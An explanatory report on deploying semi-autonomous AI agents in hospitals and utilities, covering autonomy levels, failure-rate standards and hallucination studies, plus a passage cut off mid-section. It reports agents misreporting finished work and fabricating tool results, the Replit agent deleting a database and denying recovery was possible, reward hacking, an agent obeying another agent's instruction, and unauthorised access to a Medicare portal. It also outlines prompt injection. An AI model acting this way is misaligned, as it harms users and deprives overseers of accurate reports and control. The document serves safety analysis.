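# Trust, auditability and data governance for semi-autonomous AI agents in safety-critical settings

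## AI agents and the settings where their mistakes can injure people

An AI agent is software in which a model chooses an action, carries it out through other programs, and uses the result to choose the next one. The model is usually a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. Once developers connect such a model to a hospital's record system or a utility's maintenance software, its output can send an order or open a work ticket. Most mistakes of this kind only waste someone's time, but in a hospital or a waterworks they can kill someone. The people who run such places need to know what evidence would justify relying on an agent, whether they could reconstruct and judge its actions afterwards (auditability), and who decides which data it may read, use and pass on (data governance).

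### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent's basic cycle as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until the task is complete or a person has to step in. In a simplified version of one turn, the surrounding software sends the model a text containing the task, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model outputs a short request that names one tool and fills in its inputs, such as a search for one patient's current medicines. The software, not the model, runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which then produces the next request.

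Nobody writes an AI agent's sequence of steps in advance. In Anthropic's example of an expense claim, an agent works through a traveller's receipts until the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Nothing the agent has read so far mentions the cap, so it may pause, ask permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, and continue with a revised plan. Anthropic divides such a system into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can reach. Changing any one of them changes what the agent can do, even if the model stays the same.

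A simple chatbot has a model but no tools. If it gives a wrong dose in reply to a question, a person has to believe the answer and act on it before anyone is harmed. An agent with an ordering tool can put the same wrong dose into an order.

Agents are also less predictable than conventional automation. A programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that opens valves and starts pumps, follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as closing the inlet when the tank is nine-tenths full. An engineer can read every rule before the controller goes into service, and the same readings in the same state produce the same action. A language model has no equivalent set of rules to read, and its output can vary even when the input is the same. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure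 Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, notes that this is because developers usually build in some randomness. An agent's next step also depends on whatever text it has just read.

This flexibility is the reason to use an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, lists work towards "underspecified objectives" among the things that set agents apart from earlier language-model systems. Somebody has to foresee the hotel cap for a controller to handle it, but not for an agent. The same flexibility means that nobody can check an agent's behaviour by reading a list of rules.

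### Degrees of autonomy

An agent with little autonomy reads a patient's record and proposes a dose, and a person enters the order. An agent with more autonomy prepares the order itself and sends it once a person has approved it. A highly autonomous agent sends the order without waiting for approval, and the person learns about it from a log.

Engineers have graded machines like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and cites the car industry's levels of driving automation as proof that regulators can build on such a scale. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels and names each one after the role that remains for the user:

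- An **operator** directs every action.
- A **collaborator** plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point.
- A **consultant** supplies expertise and preferences while the agent runs the work.
- An **approver** steps in only when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission.
- An **observer** can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and has no other way to intervene.

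A semi-autonomous agent takes some steps alone, while a person approves, supervises or can stop other steps. This covers the levels at which the person is a collaborator, consultant or approver. When the person is an operator, the agent takes no step without a command. An observer can shut down the whole agent but cannot block a single action and let the rest continue.

Researchers disagree about whether any AI agent has reached the highest level of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* places two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at the observer level, the highest on its scale. The disagreement seems to be more about what "fully" means than about either system.

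A single agent can also have different levels of autonomy for different actions. Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. A hospital also has to set permissions for each action, because reading a record, drafting an order and sending it carry very different risks.

### What makes a system safety-critical

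A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, destroy equipment or badly damage the environment, as with an infusion pump. A system is mission-critical if an organisation cannot do its work without it. If a hospital's billing software goes down for a week, the hospital may be in serious financial trouble, but no patient has received the wrong drug. A security-critical system, such as the service that checks staff passwords, protects information and other systems against misuse. CISA also distinguishes safety from security, using "safety" only for physical safety and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

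A single system can belong to all of these categories, and one kind of failure can lead to another. For example, an intruder who gets past the password service can change a patient's dose. The term "safety-critical" describes how software is used rather than the software itself. The same language model might write a canteen menu and an insulin order, but only writing the insulin order is safety-critical.

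### Why the tolerated failure rate depends on the harm

Every machine fails sometimes, so engineers have to decide how often each failure is acceptable. Risk combines the likelihood of an event with the severity of its consequences. If the consequences become more severe, the likelihood must fall to keep the risk the same.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, contains an illustrative matrix that classes risks by how often an event would happen and how severe it would be. For an event with a frequency between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per year, the risk is unacceptable in any circumstance if the event would kill several people. If it would kill one person, the risk is tolerable only where reducing it is impracticable or the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the gain. If it would cause major injuries but no deaths, the risk is tolerable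 once further reduction would cost more than the improvement is worth.

When a risk is too high, engineers add a safety function, such as a valve that cuts off the gas when the pressure climbs. The risk assessment then assigns that function a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often the function may fail.

| Level | Functions needed once a year or less: chance of failure when needed | Functions needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
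|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each safety integrity level (SIL) is ten times stricter than the one before. A SIL 3 function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure every ten million hours, or about 1,140 years.

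The best-known limits on how often dangerous failures may occur come from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets them for large aircraft as average probabilities per flight hour. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁵ for a "major" failure condition, which might injure passengers, and 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" one, which might kill a few people. For a "catastrophic" one, which means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, the limit is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

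The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the figure of one in a billion is derived. The calculation starts from an objective of less than one accident in ten million flight hours, counting all the aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives each 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

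The FAA warns that its probability figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is insufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Designers must assume that any one component will fail during any one flight, and show that the aircraft survives. Applied to AI agents, this rule would exclude any design in which one wrong output could kill several people by itself, even if such outputs were extremely rare. The rule matters even more if testing cannot show how rare such outputs are for language models.

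### Where agents work today

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agentic systems, lists the domains where agents are deployed among the basic questions that still lack a clear answer. The best data come from a single company, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. About 73% of calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

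These figures are only partly reassuring. In a sample of that size, 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls. One of the riskier clusters, in which agents retrieved patients' medical records, had an average risk score of 4.4 out of 10. Claude itself assigned the scores and categories, and Anthropic could not tell which calls were simulations or whether somebody reviewed the results later.

In industry, the position of an agent matters as much as the number of agents. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes such as pumps, valves and power lines. Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which stacks it in levels from the machinery at the bottom to the office at the top. CISA and its partners used the model to sort established and potential uses of AI:

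| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
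| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and stores of past data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and enterprise systems | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of plant data |

Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3, and language models to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant has exported. A language model at these levels cannot directly control a valve, but it can affect one if the people who control the valve act on its maintenance plan. The table gives examples, not survey results, so it cannot show how many plants follow this pattern.

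There is little evidence from utilities. ASD's ACSC and its partners state that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but they name no utility and give no count. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

Hospitals have published more. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on Scout, a platform used at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Scout searches patient records, summarises them with citations and drafts text, so it belongs near the "suggests" end of the scale of autonomy. Over 11 months, 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks with it, and 1,768 clinical users started within 29 days of the system-wide launch. This is strong evidence that clinicians will take up such a tool quickly, but it doesn't show how often the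 summaries were wrong.

Other hospital studies explicitly call their systems agents. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) covers the development and evaluation of agents that run on site in a Japanese university hospital. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) concerns an agent inside an electronic health record. Employees and contractors of its vendor, Canvas Medical, conducted the analysis, and the company paid for the clinicians' work on the scoring criteria, so the paper is best read as a developer's account of its own product.

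### An invented example: the pharmacy agent

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an agent to prepare medication orders. The example and its figures are invented, but the agent's tools resemble ones that researchers already use in tests. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), agents retrieve patient data with search tools and place orders with separate "create" tools, on a fresh test server for each task.

The pharmacy agent has four tools. It can search a patient's record, look up the hospital's drug reference, draft an order, and send an order to the dispensing system, which releases the medicine. The record includes current medicines, allergies, body weight, laboratory results and clinical notes, including letters from doctors outside the hospital. The agent can use the first three tools without approval, but it can send an order only after a pharmacist has seen and approved the draft.

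A typical run begins when a doctor requests an antibiotic. The agent searches the patient's record, finds a laboratory result that indicates weak kidneys, looks up the reduced dose for such patients, and drafts the order. The pharmacist approves, corrects or rejects the draft, and the agent sends whatever the pharmacist has approved. The agent is semi-autonomous because it reads and drafts alone, while a person controls the step with physical consequences. In a factory, the equivalent would be an agent on the business network whose approved requests go directly to a controller.

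At worst, a mistake by the agent could kill a patient, through a tenfold overdose, a drug to which the patient is severely allergic, or an otherwise correct order entered under the wrong patient's name. This would happen only if the agent drafted the fatal order and the pharmacist approved it. For this reason, some engineers would call the agent "safety-related" and reserve "safety-critical" for systems that can do the harm unaided. The agent, the pharmacist and the dispensing system together are safety-critical on any definition. An error in the drug reference or in the agent's standing instructions may kill more than one patient, because it would recur with every patient whose case matched it.

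If the pharmacy agent sends 1,000 approved orders a day and one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, the hospital has a dangerous order every ten days on average. Comparing this rate with IEC 61508 gives only a sense of scale, because the standard sets its safety integrity levels (SILs) for protective functions, and an agent that drafts orders isn't one. Even SIL 1, the most lenient level, requires a function in continuous use to average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or a little over 11 years. The agent would send about 4.2 million orders in that time.

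## How a false output becomes a harmful action

A hallucination is a plausible but false output that a system presents as fact. An agent can act on its own hallucination and then base its next step on the result.

Language models hallucinate partly because training rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student facing a hard exam. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. A developer who trains for the highest score therefore trains the model to guess. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known tests to stop penalising uncertain answers.

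### Hallucinations, bad data and omissions

An agent can invent a fact, such as a body weight that isn't in the patient's record. It can invent a tool result, such as a laboratory value after a search that returned nothing, or a tool input, such as a patient number that nobody supplied. It can also falsely report that it has finished a task, for example by saying it checked all of a patient's medicines for interactions when it looked up only two. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) concludes that such fabrications can occur at any stage of an agent's work.

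Each of these takes different evidence to detect. A reader can spot an invented fact by checking the patient's record, but needs a log of what the tools returned to spot an invented result, and a log of what the agent did to spot a false report of completed work. For this reason, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, call false reports "overclaiming" and keep "hallucination" for statements that conflict with the input or with the world. Under the broader definition, both are hallucinations.

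Bad data causes a different kind of error. If a nurse types 70 kg for a patient who weighs 42 kg and the agent copies the figure, the output is false but faithful to its source. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy is an error of omission, even if every sentence in it is true. These kinds of error can overlap, because a model may add invented details to bad data. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review, cites evidence that models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases.

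### From an invented weight to an order

In the invented pharmacy example, a doctor requests an antibiotic for a frail woman who weighs 42 kg, but nobody has entered her weight in the record. The hospital's drug reference gives a dose of 5 mg per kilogram, so she should receive 210 mg.

1. The agent searches the record for her weight. The record system returns an empty field with the status "ok", because the search itself worked.
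2. The model fills the gap with 70 kg, a typical adult weight.
3. The agent looks up the dose per kilogram and multiplies correctly, which gives 350 mg, two-thirds too much.
4. It drafts an order that shows 350 mg next to a weight of 70 kg.
5. It compares the draft with the maximum adult dose in the drug reference, and the draft passes.
6. The pharmacist sees a dose that fits the weight and approves it, and the agent sends the order.

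Only the second step contains an error, and the later steps correctly process the wrong weight. In the running text that the model receives at every turn, the invented 70 kg may look exactly like a figure from the record. If the agent also files a note containing the weight, it will find 70 kg in the patient's record on its next run. The hallucination has then become bad data, and an accurate copy of the record will include it.

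Failed runs of real agents follow a similar course. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced the original error in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of which were answering research questions. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the text contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. In the pharmacy, the equivalent would be the agent retrieving a dietitian's letter that gives the weight as 42 kg and ignoring it.

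Wang and colleagues describe a published run that shows how long a false belief can last. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents fail. The runs were annotated by Claude, a language model. To check its annotations, Wang and colleagues compared them with human labels for 88 of the runs. In 37 of these, Claude placed the origin of the error earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. This fits the claim that errors start well before they become obvious, but it does not prove that Claude found the right starting point.

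### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A check that catches and repairs nine errors in ten cuts the failure rate from one in 100 steps to one in 1,000, which raises the chance to 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. To raise it to 99%, the failure rate would have to fall to about one in 5,000 steps.

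This calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that one uncorrected error spoils the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula but show experimentally that its assumptions fail. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were free of errors. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, more than half would have remained free of errors for 68 turns.

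To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model had in its history, the more it made at turn 100. A long history also reduced accuracy when every earlier answer was correct, but by less. Larger models were no less affected by past errors. "Thinking" models, which generate reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Errors therefore compound much less in some models than in others, at least on a task as simple as addition.

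Dependence between steps can also make the formula too pessimistic. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a fair coin. If two steps both succeed on heads and both fail on tails, the pair has a 50% chance of success, but multiplying the steps' individual chances gives 25%. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. An agent's early errors tend to cause later ones, so its failures cluster in the same runs, as in the first example.

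Whether 61% is too high or too low depends on how the 99% was measured. If 99% is the accuracy of the first step, later steps may be less accurate, in which case 61% is too high. If it is an average over all the steps of many runs, the errors may be concentrated in a few runs, and more than 61% of runs may be free of errors.

The 95% figure is more fragile because it assumes the check catches all errors equally well. A second model that reads the same text as the agent will find the same 70 kg, and may well approve the dose for the same reason the agent did. A program that fetches the weight from the record again avoids this problem.

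### Error rates in model-written medical text

The best measurements of clinical hallucination come from studies in which clinicians graded a model's text line by line or note by note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) evaluates notes that GPT-4 wrote from 25 primary-care consultations, using 18 combinations of instructions and workflow. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) evaluates notes drafted by an AI scribe that listened to real appointments at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The doctors who had held the appointments graded a sample of the notes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*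 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports physicians' reviews of advice that GPT-4o gave to clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024.

| Study | System | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | AI scribe | 11.5% of 356 notes | 18% of 356 notes |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3.4% of 1,469 responses | No overall rate |

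These percentages are not comparable because they count different things. The 1.47% in the GPT-4 study is a share of sentences, and each note had about 29. That means 191 false sentences in 450 notes, or roughly two for every five notes. The same study rated 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions as "major", meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84.

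Small changes in the set-up greatly affected the results. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing each note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 across the 25 notes. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. No single figure can represent the hallucination rate of medical AI, and results for models from 2023 and 2024 may not apply to newer models.

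The doctors at Davis found errors that would matter a great deal in a pharmacy, including a wrong dose in a treatment plan and a made-up instruction to start aspirin. Of the 356 notes, 19 (5.3%) contained an error with a risk of serious harm. The hypothetical pharmacy sends one dangerously wrong order in 10,000. If its agent's drafts contained dangerous errors as often as those notes did, the pharmacist would have to catch more than 99.8% of the dangerous drafts to reach that rate. Writing notes and drafting orders are different tasks, so this comparison gives only a sense of scale.

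Clinicians do not catch all potentially harmful advice. In the Kenyan clinics, 115 of the 1,469 responses contained such advice, most often about medication, and the reviewers found 67 of these recommendations partly or fully reflected in the final record. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice. The clinicians' own first notes raised safety concerns in 37% of cases, and the tool helped reduce the risk in 118 of them. A fair evaluation of such a tool has to count the errors it removes as well as those it adds.

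### Agents that misreport tool results and finished work

An agent's false statements about its own tools are easier to measure, because researchers control what the tools return. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin result, and made every tool call return something unusable. With typical operator instructions, 14.1% of responses either gave a value the tool had not supplied or included an invented reason for withholding one.

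The rate of false answers depended almost entirely on how the tool failed. When it returned an error message, the model gave no false answers. When it returned the status "ok" with an empty result, as in the pharmacy example, 8.1% of responses were false. When it returned "ok" with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]", 45.3% were false. That figure includes answers that passed on the placeholder as if it were the value, so the model made up a number less often than 45.3% suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, showed the same pattern. Sethi and colleagues used another Gemini model to judge the responses, and checked its judgments against a person's on only 30 of them.

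Some agents fabricate parts of their working environment. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested an agent on setting up software projects, including two that could not be set up correctly. The agent fabricated the missing software components in all 48 runs on those two projects. Asking it only to report whether the tests passed, rather than to make them pass, made no difference.

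False reports of completed work persist in much newer models. Smyth and colleagues gave agents five reviewing tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and used the tool logs to see which files each agent had opened. They tested twelve models:

- Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5
- GPT-5.6 luna, terra and sol
- Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B

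In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent ended by explicitly claiming to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. Together, these two outcomes accounted for 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 and 96% for GPT-5.6 luna, the lowest and highest shares among the models. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

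Smyth and colleagues designed long tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates do not apply to agents' work in general. They suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, in which case the behaviour would be partly a problem of pursuing the wrong goal.

Other false reports begin with a real check that covers too little. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent had to add the same indexes to every version of a database table. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped the indexes under a condition the tests did not cover. A log that showed only "tests passed" would have supported the false report.

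### The Replit incident

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live business database and then gave its user false information about the damage. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business network SaaStr, was building an app with the agent. According to Tom's Hardware, he discovered that the agent had deleted the database during a freeze on all changes.

The deletion was a forbidden action, and the hallucination came after it. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, was impossible. He tried it anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

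Accounts differ on whether the data was permanently lost. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports permanent data loss and that the agent fabricated data to cover up its error. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data, and his own posts support this. The monitor labels its summary as AI-generated. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

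The agent also produced a confession of "a catastrophic error in judgment", quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The confession is poor evidence of what went wrong, because the same model generated the false claim about the rollback.

The incident disrupted a business, but the system was not safety-critical because the database controlled nothing that could injure anyone. A hospital or utility, however, might rely on an agent's report in the same way when deciding how to recover from a failure. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving rollbacks and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they do not make its statements more accurate.

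### What retrieval, source checks and abstention can do

Retrieval fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so that the model does not have to rely on what it absorbed in training. It helps most with facts the model could not otherwise know, such as today's laboratory results, but the model can still copy them incorrectly. GPT-4 made errors in Asgari and colleagues' experiments even though it always had the full transcript. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary, drawn from a patient's own record, that called the narrowing of a heart valve "severe" when it was recorded as "moderate". Retrieval can also return nothing, an outdated document or another patient's file.

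A source check compares each claim with the evidence for it. In the pharmacy, a program could require every number in a draft order to cite an entry in the record, fetch that entry again, and reject the draft if the number and the entry differed. The invented 70 kg would fail because it has no entry to cite.

Checks by other models are less dependable. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, found that dividing the reasoning among several agents still left an average hallucination rate of 20.6% across six models, down from 33.6%. Either kind of source check can also miss omissions, because when an output leaves out an allergy, there is no claim to check.

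Abstention means declining to answer when the evidence is missing. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin each answer with a line marking the retrieval as "OK" or "FAILED", false answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. With the standard instructions of CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, the same addition reduced the rate proportionally less, from 28.3% to 6.1%. Asgari and colleagues also let GPT-4 write "unknown" for missing information, and major hallucinations fell from four to one, but they changed other instructions at the same time and the counts are very small.

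Sethi and colleagues' experiment could not measure the downside of abstention, because every tool result in it was unusable and "FAILED" was always the right answer. A model that also answered "FAILED" to good results would have scored perfectly, but in a pharmacy it would hold up every order. Hospitals would need to know how often an agent abstains when the record contains the weight.

Hallucination may be impossible to eliminate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all possible inputs. The proof does not give a rate, so it leaves open how rare hallucinations could become on a particular hospital's inputs.

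Bad data can get past all three remedies. Suppose a nurse weighs the 42 kg woman in pounds and enters the reading, 93, as kilograms. The agent retrieves the figure correctly, the figure passes the source check because it matches the record, and nothing prompts the model to abstain. The agent drafts an order for 465 mg, more than twice the right dose. To stop the order, a pharmacist must notice that 93 kg cannot be right, or separate equipment must enforce a dose limit.

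## How a wrongly pursued goal becomes a harmful action

An agent can also do harm when every fact it uses is correct. Suppose the hypothetical pharmacy agent finds both the recorded weight of 93 kg and a dietitian's letter that gives 42 kg. It correctly sends the doctor a query about the difference. But because the hospital wants a short queue, the agent marks the query as resolved before the doctor has answered, which lets a dangerous order through.

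### Inferring a goal from behaviour

An agent has a misaligned goal when it acts as if it were pursuing an objective that differs from what its principals intended. Its principals are the people and organisations it acts for, such as the hospital that runs it and the pharmacist who uses it. This definition depends only on the agent's behaviour, so it applies whether or not a language model can want anything.

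An agent that aims to settle doubts and an agent that aims to empty the queue behave identically as long as doctors answer promptly. To tell them apart, a tester has to create a situation in which the two goals lead to different actions. For example, if the tester withholds the doctor's reply, leaving the query open fits the first goal and closing it fits the second. Because a model's output varies, the tester has to repeat this with different patients, wordings and deadlines.

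### The pharmacy queue

Suppose the pharmacy agent raises 40 queries a day about doubtful orders. It can settle 30 from the patients' records, but the other ten need a doctor's answer, and six of those answers arrive before the shift ends. An agent that works as the hospital intends closes 36 queries and leaves four open, while an agent that marks everything as resolved closes all 40.

If the developer trains the agent with a reward of one point per closed query, false closures earn four extra points a day, and training will tend to make them more common. A score that the hospital keeps only for its own statistics does not have this effect. An instruction to keep the queue as short as possible can also make false closures more common, even without further training, because it is part of the model's input at every turn.

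Closing the query also removes the warning from the pharmacist's screen. The pharmacist sees a dose of 465 mg next to a weight of 93 kg, with no open query, and approves the order. A person still approves every order at the hospital, but without the information that would have led them to stop this one.

The hospital could ask the developer to penalise false closures. If somebody checks a share *q* of closures and deducts *c* points for each false one, a false closure scores 1 − *qc* points on average, while an open query scores nothing. If the checker reviews one closure in 20, the penalty must exceed 20 points to make a false closure score worse than an open query. The checker also needs proof of the doctor's reply from a source other than the agent's notes.

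### Four causes of the same log entry

The log shows that the agent marked a query as resolved although no doctor had replied. At least four causes could have produced this entry.

The first is a badly stated objective. If the instructions say "close every query by the end of the shift", a conscientious temporary worker might do the same. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a real case. Anthropic had told Claude models to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions set no limits on where to look and wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. The models reached real companies, which the stated objective did not exclude.

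Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way that its author did not intend. In the pharmacy, the software might keep a query open until the reply box contains text, and the agent might itself type "noted" there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns reward in training by exploiting such a loophole.

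An agent may also pursue a goal it acquired in training even when its instructions are quite different. Such an agent would falsely close queries even with no deadline and an explicit rule against doing so. OpenAI found signs of this in an internal research model. During one training run that contributed to the model, attempts to find hidden files or the code that graded its work became more common, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour.

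Finally, an outsider may have planted an instruction in something the agent reads. Engineers call this prompt injection. For example, a letter in the patient's record might include an instruction for automated systems to treat all queries about this patient as settled. OpenAI describes a similar failure between two of its own agents. One had paused before running code on another company's system because its task did not cover that. The other posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation, although the message came from neither its user nor its developer.

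An investigator can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time and running the same orders again:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly stated objective | State that only a doctor's answer resolves a query | False closures stop |
| Loophole | Keep the wording, but make the software confirm that a doctor sent the reply | False closures stop, or the agent finds another shortcut |
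| Goal acquired in training | Remove the deadline and the score, and compare earlier versions of the model | False closures continue, and are more common in later versions |
| Planted instruction | Remove the suspect document | False closures stop, and had occurred only in runs that read it |

A harmful action can have more than one cause, since a model trained on badly stated objectives may learn to look for loopholes everywhere. A hospital can make most of these changes itself, but only the developer has the earlier versions of the model and the training records. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the evaluation organisation METR wants independent investigators to establish whether specific training runs reinforced a misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

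### A gym booking and a question about skin medicines

Only one of the 2026 incidents described here involved an agent in public use. In a notice of 11 August, Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), summarised an ABC News report from the day before that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permits, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

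ASD treats the incident as an example of goal misalignment and links it to specification gaming. It also lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make such behaviour more likely. ASD's notice does not include the user's request. If the user asked for a place "whatever it takes", the objective was badly stated, but if they simply asked for a booking, a loophole is the better explanation.

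The agent in the Medicare incident also had an everyday task. OpenAI had assigned an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to a company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It gained unauthorised access to the portal, ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own.

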